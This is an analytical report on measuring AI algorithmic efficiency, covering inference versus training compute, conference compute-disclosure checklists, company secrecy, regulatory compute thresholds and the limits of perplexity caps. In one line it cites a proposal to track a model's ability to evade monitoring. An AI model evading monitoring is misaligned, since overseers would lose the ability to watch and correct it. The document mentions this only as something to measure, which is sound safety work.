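Epoch AI estimates that teaching models to reason improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the compute used while a model learns to predict text. That would be one of the largest efficiency gains in the field if only training were counted, but reasoning models also use more compute to answer.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this can cancel the saving. Suppose a reasoning model has 100 billion parameters and learned from two trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained with ten times more compute, divided equally between size and text, would have 3.2 times as many parameters and so need 3.2 times as much compute per token. If the reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens per answer where the bigger one writes 500, it uses about six times as much compute per answer:

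Reasoning model: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10,000 = 2.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Bigger model: 2 × 3.2 × 10¹¹ × 500 = 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

The factor of 2 is the usual estimate of operations per parameter for each token. At this rate, the extra compute used for answering would cancel the training saving after about 6.4 billion answers. A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach that number within a week. The token counts are invented, and the calculation ignores the compute used for the reasoning training, but it shows why comparing training compute alone can rank two methods in the wrong order when a model is widely used.

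### Why a price is not a measure of compute

Dollar figures are easy to get and useful to buyers, but they depend on decisions that have nothing to do with algorithms. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, then less than three months old, at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Of that nearly sevenfold fall, a factor of five came from lower token prices, and only about 1.3 from everything else. OpenAI had charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, and charges $2 and $10 for Sol. Sol may be a smaller model that needs less computation per token, or OpenAI may be accepting a smaller margin. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model.

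Cost and token use can move in opposite directions. GPT-6.1 Sol produced about 10 to 30% more output than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, but cost 31% less per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI had raised its discount for re-reading stored text from 90% to 95%, which halved the price of re-reading.

Some prices are subsidized, so Gundlach and colleagues left out models with a listed price of zero, which they took to be promotional offers. They also ignored price increases that occurred because cheap providers dropped old models. Companies that sell reasoning models usually hide the reasoning and bill for it by the token, so customers can't check what they are paying for. For some systems, ARC Prize has had to estimate costs from another model's prices.

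The price paid for an answer can be far higher than the cost of the energy used to produce it. For its comparison with people, ARC Prize paid human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The energy their brains used would cost about 0.067 cents if bought as electricity, roughly 19,000 times less.

Publishing cost beside scores helps people choose a model, whereas Hernandez and Brown's 2020 proposal was meant to separate progress in algorithms from growth in compute. The closest match to their proposal is a chart in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* that tracks the cost per task of reaching fixed levels of capability over time. It keeps performance fixed, as an efficiency record does, but measures what customers pay to run a model instead of the compute used to train it.

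Reporting the cost of answering comes closer to what Schwartz and colleagues wanted, since they asked for the compute used to run a model as well as to train it. For open models, researchers can already estimate that compute by multiplying the tokens processed by twice the number of parameters used per token. For closed models, a company could publish the FLOP per answer without revealing its prices or margins. Either figure would need to include discarded attempts and be reported with the effort setting and harness used. Training compute should be reported too, because developers can reduce the compute needed per answer by training more, and vice versa.

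## Do papers report their compute, and what does it cost authors to do so?

An efficiency figure can't exist unless researchers publish how much compute they used, and several large conferences already ask for this. At NeurIPS, every submission must include a checklist, and the organisers reject papers without one before review. In the checklist's item on compute, NeurIPS asks authors for:

1. The type of hardware, such as ordinary processors or graphics processing units (GPUs), with its memory and storage, and whether it was an internal cluster or a cloud service.
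2. The compute used for each experimental run.
3. An estimate of the total compute.
4. Whether the whole project took more compute than the experiments in the paper, for example because of preliminary or failed runs.

Full answers would cover much of what Schwartz and colleagues wanted, but authors can decline to give the numbers. They must answer yes, no or "not applicable" for themselves, and a "no" with a reason is acceptable. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

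A yes or no answer about compute reporting means little on its own. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, answered "no" because their local cluster had not logged its use, but added that a modern GPU could repeat the experiments in less than 24 hours. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, answered "yes". Their appendix states that they ran all the language-model experiments on a single H100 and that a reinforcement learning run took eight hours. It gives no project total and doesn't mention unreported runs. At top speed, an H100 does about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations in eight hours, so readers can work out an upper limit for one run but not for the project. The "no" is arguably more informative, since it came with a limit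 on all the experiments.

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main language-processing conferences, has a checklist that asks for the number of parameters, the total computational budget and the hardware. The budget should cover all experiments, including those left out of the paper, and can be an estimate. The checklist, which Dodge helped write, draws partly on *Show Your Work*. For its 2021 conference, NAACL had also asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs in its *Reproducibility Checklist*.

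Other conferences ask for less. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, compared the rules of eight conferences. ICML asks whether a paper reports the amount of compute and type of hardware used, while ICLR and COLM let authors mention compute in an optional statement.

| Information | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
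| Type of hardware | Yes | Yes |
| Compute for each run | Yes | No |
| Total compute | Yes, as an estimate | Yes |
| Failed and preliminary runs | Whether they added to the total | Yes, within the total |
| Number of parameters | No | Yes |
| FLOP | No | No |
| Score after each amount of compute | No | No |

An efficiency record needs the items in the last two rows, but neither checklist includes them. The checklists are mainly meant to help other people repeat an experiment, and for that they only need to know which machine to use and for how long.

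### How many papers give the figures

The *Green AI* survey of 60 papers recorded what researchers were trying to improve, and later studies have counted what they disclose. *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2023) counted results on 20 popular benchmarks listed by Papers with Code, a website that collected leaderboards. ImageNet had 931 entries with an accuracy figure and 480 with some measure of efficiency, such as FLOP, running time or number of parameters. The other 19 benchmarks had 1,731 entries with accuracy and 136 (8%) with efficiency. Ten of those 19 had no efficiency figures, including a standard test of English-to-French translation, one of the two tasks on OpenAI's tracker.

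Hao and colleagues looked at 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Only 16.5% reported the number of GPUs, and 24.2% reported the GPU type. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because a small language model, GPT-4o mini, extracted the figures from the PDFs and may have missed some.

Hao and colleagues also surveyed first authors about 312 papers, many of them from outside the main set, and two researchers read those papers by hand. But the published results of that check look wrong. Hao and colleagues write that the readers found a GPU count in 172 papers. In the survey, authors gave a count for 288 papers, and the software found one in 116. The difference between those two numbers is also 172, and the figures for GPU type and running time match in the same way. Most likely the paper labels the number of missing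 figures as the number found.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, give better figures for language processing. They covered 13,921 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, after testing their software on 400 hand-labelled papers. The share of papers reporting both the GPU model and the number used rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Some of the other papers had no GPU to report because their authors only queried a commercial model online.

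Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that had reported using GPUs, and only 92 (38.3%) gave any sign of how much computation the work took, such as running time, the number of runs or the number of tokens processed. They read only the passages about GPUs, so they may have missed figures elsewhere. The 92 papers gave such different kinds of information that nobody could convert it all to GPU hours without guessing. About half of all the papers named a GPU model, so if the 240 are typical, only about a fifth gave both the GPU model and some sign of how much it was used.

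The published counts are often incomplete too. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs stated in the paper with the number the first author gave in the survey. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 65 cases (46.4%), fewer in 21 (15.0%), and the same number in 54 (38.6%). Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper. Others had used several clusters and described only the setup that handled most of the experiments.

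Published figures probably tend to understate the hardware behind a project. In the survey, authors who gave a higher figure than their paper did outnumbered those who gave a lower one three to one. The survey relied on volunteers and their memories, but faulty memory should produce errors in both directions.

Many authors can estimate how long their GPUs ran when asked. In the survey, authors gave estimates for 281 papers, but GPT-4o mini found a running time in only about 11% of those papers.

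### Why a GPU count is not an efficiency figure

The count and type of GPU give two of the numbers that Epoch AI's hardware method needs, the number of chips and their top speed. They don't give the running time, which can vary widely. Suppose two papers each report eight A100s, a common type of GPU. At 40% of top speed, these chips do about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour and 2.6 × 10²¹ in thirty days. That 720-fold difference is much larger than the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured over seven years.

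Chen and colleagues describe their measure as one of hardware capability, not compute used. They multiply the number of GPUs by the top speed of each, using the largest setup a paper reports. A student who ran one GPU for months could use more compute than a company that ran 64 for an afternoon, but the company would rank far higher.

Given the running time, a reader could estimate the compute, but would still have to guess what fraction of its top speed the hardware reached. A total for the project also wouldn't give an efficiency record unless the paper listed the main training run separately and included its learning curve.

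### What it costs authors

Hernandez and Brown thought the figures were easy to get, and they were mostly right about the final training run. Failed runs take more work to count. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the typical project had four contributors and lasted about four months. To report the true total, all four would have to record every run on every machine from the first day, including runs that crashed after ten minutes. Zhou and colleagues estimate from experience that at least half of experiments serve only to choose settings, so a total without them could leave out most of the runs. Reconstructing these runs just before a deadline is difficult, which is a good reason to accept estimates.

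Lewandowski and colleagues had a different problem, since their cluster kept no record of chip use for them to copy. The cluster's administrators could solve this for every user by logging who used which chips and for how long. Researchers can also use programs such as Weights & Biases, MLflow and Neptune, which record settings, scores and machine information while a model trains. These programs remove much of the clerical work, but someone still has to decide which runs belong to which paper.

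There is little evidence on how many hours this takes. Chen and colleagues cite *NLP Reproducibility for All*, a 2023 study by Storks and others, on the burdens of reporting and reproducibility. But that study is about beginners trying to reproduce published results, so it is better evidence of the extra work poor documentation causes readers than of the work authors do to write it.

Fair comparisons take compute as well as time. Suppose a team has trained one model with a new method, using an amount of training text proportional to model size. Halving the size then cuts the compute to a quarter. Training three more models at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the size would add 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64, or about 33%, to the original compute. Training a baseline at all four sizes as well would bring the total to about 2.7 times the compute of the original run.

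Tuning can easily take more compute than that. If the team tries 20 settings for each method on the half-size model, the 40 runs use ten times the compute of the original run. On the smallest model they use only 0.6 times as much as the original run, but the team then needs a reliable rule for transferring the settings to larger models, and some of the Muon comparisons went wrong at this step. Training a model twice the original size takes four times the compute of the original run, or eight times with a baseline.

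Conferences could reasonably ask all authors to report the compute they used, because this takes some time but no extra experiments. Tuning baselines and testing several model sizes takes much more work, so conferences should ask for these only when authors claim that their method is more efficient in general.

### Groups with little compute

Hernandez and Brown hoped that efficiency records would bring credit to people who can't afford large training runs. Some of these people already get attention without such records. Chen and colleagues took the papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave both the model and number of GPUs, and ranked those papers by hardware capability. Each year, the top 20% of papers had 84 to 90% of the total capability but received only 27 to 32% of the citations and 20 to 33% of the awards.

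The 20% of papers with the most capable hardware have a modest advantage, since they get more than the roughly 20% of citations expected if hardware made no difference. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others. The others still made up about seven in ten of the most-cited papers because there are four times as many of them. After adjusting for topic, year, conference and team size, Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in hardware capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations. On another standard measure of citations, the rise was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

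This is encouraging, but it includes only accepted papers, so it leaves out any that reviewers rejected because the experiments were too small. Hao and colleagues compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only one of their eight conferences that publishes its rejections. The rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average, but the two groups overlapped almost completely and the sample was small. Citations also don't show what people valued in a paper. A group with one GPU may be cited for a dataset or an analysis, which doesn't show whether a training method that uses little compute gets the credit it deserves.

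Reporting compute could also hurt small groups. Reviewers who see that a team used one GPU for a weekend may ask for a larger experiment, which the team may be unable to afford. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. The request can be scientifically reasonable, because some efficiency gains shrink or disappear in larger models. But a reviewer can instead ask the authors to limit their claim to the sizes they tested, which requires no new experiments.

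COLM, a conference on language modelling, gives its reviewers the clearest advice about computing resources. According to Hao and colleagues, its guidelines state that "most researchers do not have access to large-scale compute". The guidelines say that some small-scale results won't hold at larger scales, but that the conference should take a chance on them anyway. Hao and colleagues found no specific advice on computing resources in the reviewer instructions of NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML.

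Conferences could also ask for compute totals after accepting a paper. NeurIPS already does this with funding. Authors must disclose support such as donated GPUs and cloud computing, but only in the final version. If compute totals came this late, reviewers couldn't use them against a small group. They also couldn't reward a result for using little compute, but authors whose main claim is efficiency would presumably include the figures from the start.

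Small groups depend at least as much on what larger groups report as on their own reporting. If a university team publishes its compute and a company publishes only a better score, nobody can tell which method is more efficient. If only small groups followed a reporting rule, they would risk demands for more experiments and get little credit in return.

### Forms, logs and signed records

The simplest improvement would be to ask for numbers instead of a yes or no. Authors now mostly answer "yes" and point to a section of the paper, which is why both large studies needed language models to search through PDFs. The ACL Rolling Review checklist has been part of the online submission form since February 2024, so the organisers could add boxes for the type and number of chips, the hours and FLOP of the main run, and the hours and number of runs for the whole project. The form would need to let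 authors mark a figure as an estimate or as unknown, because authors might otherwise make up numbers to fill a compulsory box.

Disclosure rules seem to help. Hao and colleagues report that conferences that enforce disclosure tend to have higher reporting rates, though those conferences may differ in other ways. But reporting rates can vary widely even among conferences that ask authors similar questions. ACL, EMNLP and NAACL now share a checklist, yet over the whole period from 2020 to 2025, about 40% of ACL papers and 42% of EMNLP papers reported both the GPU model and count, compared with only 25% of NAACL papers.

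Software could catch some of the gaps before submission. NeurIPS has invited authors to try an experimental language-model assistant that gives feedback on whether a paper meets the checklist's standards. A tool like this could flag a paper that answers "yes" on compute but gives no project total, though it could not verify a total that was given.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that ordinary logs have the same weakness, because authors choose which runs to record and share, and can edit the logs before sharing them. Their system, K-Veritas, records an experiment's scores, settings, processor time, memory use and how busy the chips were as it runs, along with digital fingerprints of the code and output. An independent service then signs the record with a key that the authors don't have, so any later change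 makes the signature invalid. The system doesn't need access to the training data.

The system's most useful feature for efficiency figures is that it also registers failed and interrupted runs. The final record includes the number of runs that took place and the number the authors kept, which would make it harder to hide a long search for good settings. But Keita and Homan acknowledge that the system can't detect runs done outside it. A compromised operating system could also give it false readings.

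Signed compute records would be excessive for most papers, because the usual problem is that nobody wrote down how much compute was used. They make more sense for public efficiency competitions, where entrants have a reason to hide how much compute they used for tuning. The NanoGPT speedrun already requires logs and code for each record, but a log of the winning run doesn't show how many other runs were needed to find it.

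## Why might companies, or the field, decline to publish efficiency figures?

Many companies would keep the amount of compute behind their models private even if every computer cluster logged its own use and they could look up the figure without effort. Some people who worry about dangerous AI would want them to keep it private. Other critics doubt that the field should focus so much on efficiency.

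### The commercial case for secrecy

A company that needs a third of its rivals' compute to reach a given score can train three times as many models for the same money, or charge less for the same quality. These advantages can be large, since Mertens and colleagues found some developers up to 61 times more efficient than others. Competitors can't learn the company's method from a published figure, but they can learn that a better method exists and roughly how much it is worth, which helps them decide whether to keep looking for it.

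Publishing a model's training compute can also reveal more than the company intended. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. If a company published a total of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a training set of 20 trillion tokens, readers could calculate that its model uses about 500 billion parameters for each token. Competitors and customers could then estimate what an answer costs to produce and compare that with the price.

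Most companies do not publish efficiency figures. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers grade AI developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the 2025 edition. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The value of secrecy to frontier companies is disputed. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute, and that private methods matter mainly for smaller models. But their data end in March 2025, and a December 2026 statement from Anthropic suggests otherwise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report,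 McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He accepted that disclosure had a competitive downside, but thought the subject had become too important for secrecy.

The statement gives an upper limit for "most" models without naming any, so nobody can use it to place a particular Claude model on an efficiency trend. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in backslashN's Shortform (2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had exceeded that limit.

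When companies keep their compute figures secret, outsiders can misjudge how efficient their models are. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. If they assume 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that took 10²⁶, they underestimate its efficiency by a factor of three, which is about a year of progress according to several published estimates.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind also described its own rate of progress and attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. A better training method could have produced the same score. To check DeepMind's explanation, a reader would need to know how much compute went into training that model and the ones before it.

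### Loss curves without compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published figures that they used to keep private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use perplexity to compare their models and agree on safety limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and its logarithm is the loss that the NanoGPT speedrun uses as a target. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's numbers would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

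*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these losses are in natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the models at 0.76.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models that OpenAI had disclosed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. All the measurements use a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the acceleration could come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure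 of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that.

Anthropic replied within two weeks with its own loss curve, published in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curve includes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

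These disclosures make the commercial objection look less absolute, because both companies revealed information about models that their competitors couldn't yet examine. But neither disclosed an efficiency figure. Both curves plot loss against time, not compute, so a steep fall could come from better methods, bigger training runs or both. The lists of top scores that Hernandez and Brown criticised have the same weakness.

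OpenAI could fix this without revealing its budget, the size of its models, or the total compute any of them took. Every training run that ends below 0.8 passes through 0.90 on the way, so OpenAI could publish the compute each run had used by that point as a percentage of what the first run needed. The optimizer studies found that readings taken partway through training are imperfect, but the series would still show how fast the company's methods were improving.

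### Telling a regulator in confidence

A company could also give its figures to a government that promises not to publish them. The EU's AI Act already requires something similar. Companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation that covers the compute used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. They must give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, and officials must protect trade secrets. Businesses that build products on the model receive different documents, which need not include the training compute. The public gets only a summary of the training data. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from the technical documentation unless the model is powerful enough to be classed as posing a systemic risk.

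The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. The Commission can change this threshold as algorithms improve, and it could use efficiency figures directly in doing so.

Confidential reports would serve that purpose fairly well. If officials knew the true compute for each model, they could repeat regressions like the one by Mertens and colleagues without guessing the figures for the largest private models. They could then publish the trend without company names. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, competitors might still work out whose figures were moving the average, so officials might have to publish a range or wait a year.

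But the documentation is not enough for an efficiency record, because it doesn't include the learning curve. Reporting in confidence also doesn't serve Hernandez and Brown's other aims. A researcher gets no credit for a result that only an official has seen, and a laboratory looking for a method to scale up learns nothing from it. Outside researchers also couldn't check the officials' calculations, and the tracker's 2020 entries show how easy it is to leave out a factor of three.

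### Do efficiency figures weaken compute thresholds?

Some people concerned with safety object to efficiency research itself. Governments that want to control dangerous models can set a compute threshold above which special rules apply to training. Very large training runs need thousands of chips in one place, which makes them easy to find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a stricter arrangement in which states ban training above a threshold and monitor every large cluster. Better algorithms weaken these controls by reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Governments then have to lower the threshold, and eventually the training fits on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett lists continued algorithmic progress among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse and concludes that governments might have to restrict some AI research.

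How soon this happens depends on the pace of progress, which Barnett puts at between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. For a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today:

| Training compute needed | Hardware that could supply it | Reached at 3-fold a year | Reached at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 H100 chips for 90 days | Now | Now |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 H100 chips for 90 days | 2.1 years | 7 months |
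| 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | One H100 chip for a year | 8 years | 2.2 years |

The table assumes that chips run at 40% of their top speed. The last row is probably too pessimistic because it extends the trend a long way and some of the biggest past gains shrink in small runs. The first step down is more realistic and may already have happened for some models.

In the post that Nesov was answering, backslashN concludes that Anthropic's disclosure weakens the argument for openness in a proposal called Plan A. Plan A's argument was that developers could safely publish algorithmic progress because governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit it. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, more clusters are big enough.

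The best argument against keeping efficiency figures secret is that regulators need them to adjust compute thresholds as efficiency improves. Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and wants it to cover equally capable models a year later. If it believes efficiency improves 3-fold a year, it will lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency actually improves 60-fold, the threshold should be 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rules will miss models trained with an amount of compute between those two figures.

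Anthropic supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and called that figure a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also cited an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that the rules didn't cover because they relied only on the higher threshold. Legislators need to know which models fall between the two thresholds to weigh the proposal properly.

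Much of this disagreement goes away if companies can publish an efficiency figure without publishing the method behind it. A statement that training now takes a quarter of last year's compute shows regulators the trend without telling anyone how to achieve it. Someone with a small, unmonitored cluster is helped by the method, which a paper with code and data provides. The NanoGPT speedrun and many academic papers publish complete code, so someone who accepts Barnett's argument has more reason to worry about them than about a company's compute total.

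Publishing an efficiency figure without the method still carries some risk, because knowing that a big gain is possible may encourage others to look for it or make a government feel that it is falling behind. The figure is also hard to trust, because nobody can rerun the experiment without the method. An independent auditor could inspect the training logs and confirm the figure, which seems better for a dangerous capability than either full publication or silence. For a model that labels photographs, the danger is slight, and publishing everything is more useful.

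### When the measure becomes a limit

Once a number has consequences, people change their behaviour and the number becomes less informative, an effect often called Goodhart's law. The dispute over perplexity illustrates this well because Kaplan and Pachocki agree that perplexity is informative. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

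Loss leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Developers can also shift the figure by changing the training setup or the format of the test. And a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

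| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but not the highest score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across the industry, where improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training.

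In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss by comparing open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they do, especially since companies under a cap would put far more effort into everything the cap left out.

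Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies waiting at a cap could also use the time to find more efficient ways to train, so they might advance quickly as soon as it rose.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can even favour the less accurate of two models. For example, suppose two models answer ten questions with two possible answers each. A cautious model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on eight questions and 0.4 on the other two, so it gets 80% right with an average loss of 0.59. A bold model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.001 on the tenth. It gets 90% right, but its average loss is 0.70, nearly all of it from one overconfident mistake.

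Developers could similarly game training compute figures if much depended on them. To stay under a threshold or set a record, a developer could leave out the compute used to generate training data, train the model on the outputs of a larger one that somebody else had trained, or make the finished model reason for longer. The remedy is mostly accounting, with written rules about which compute counts and an outsider who checks the figures.

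It also helps to use more than one measure. Kaplan proposes combining overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company can manipulate one number fairly easily, but moving several in the same direction without a real change is harder. Kaplan's and Pachocki's companies each measure loss with their own code, so for now outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

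Most of Kaplan's criticism applies to limits, where a number decides whether a company may train its next model. Hernandez and Brown wanted a record that people could learn from, and the worst consequence of coming second would be embarrassment. The speedruns show that people will game even a record like this, but far less is at stake than with a limit.

### Polishing old capabilities

An efficiency record can only be set for a result that somebody has already achieved, so a field that rewarded such records too generously might spend its effort on reaching old results more efficiently instead of pursuing new ones. Hernandez and Brown argue that new capabilities probably account for more algorithmic progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.

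Hernandez and Brown give the game of Go as an example. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat the best human players. The company's DQN, from 2013, had learned to play simple video games. The two suggest that simply scaling up DQN to reach AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Nobody ran that experiment, so no efficiency record includes the gain. The record for Go starts with AlphaGo's successor and shows only the eightfold saving that came after it. AlphaGo's saving is astronomically large when compared with programs that search through every possible move. Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities might represent efficiency gains of a hundredfold or more that their method can't measure.

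A loss curve also doesn't show what new capabilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. An efficiency record is at least tied to a specific task, but only one that people have already thought to test.

This is a good reason not to replace top scores with efficiency records, which Hernandez and Brown never suggested, but a weaker reason not to publish training compute. The compute used by the first model to do something is the starting point for every later efficiency record, and it is much harder to reconstruct afterwards. For example, AlexNet's figure in 2020 came from a copy of the network that didn't quite match the original's accuracy. Efficiency work also seems to have taken little away from other research so far. The NanoGPT speedrun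 aims to reproduce an old result with less compute, and it still produced Muon, a new optimizer.

### Cheaper training and total energy use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find many more uses for them. More efficient training could likewise increase total electricity use. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 million on training a specialised model, and better methods cut that to $250,000. If 30 companies now train one, total spending falls by a quarter. If 60 do, it rises by half, and electricity use rises roughly in proportion.

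Past trends give little reason to expect that more efficient algorithms will save energy. Hernandez and Brown estimate that between 2012 and 2018, algorithms became 25 times more efficient while the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. They multiply the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". Developers added the efficiency gains to the extra hardware instead of using them to buy less. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, because companies might have bought the chips anyway, and they might have needed even more without better algorithms.

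This growth is a serious problem for the aims of Schwartz and colleagues, though it fits those of Hernandez and Brown. Hiding the figures would do little to limit it, because a company that finds a more efficient method will use it whether or not it tells anyone, and using the method causes the rebound in energy use. Outsiders would lose any chance of noticing the rebound. To see it, they need each developer's total electricity use every year, including failed runs and the power used to answer questions, because compute per model can fall while the total keeps rising.
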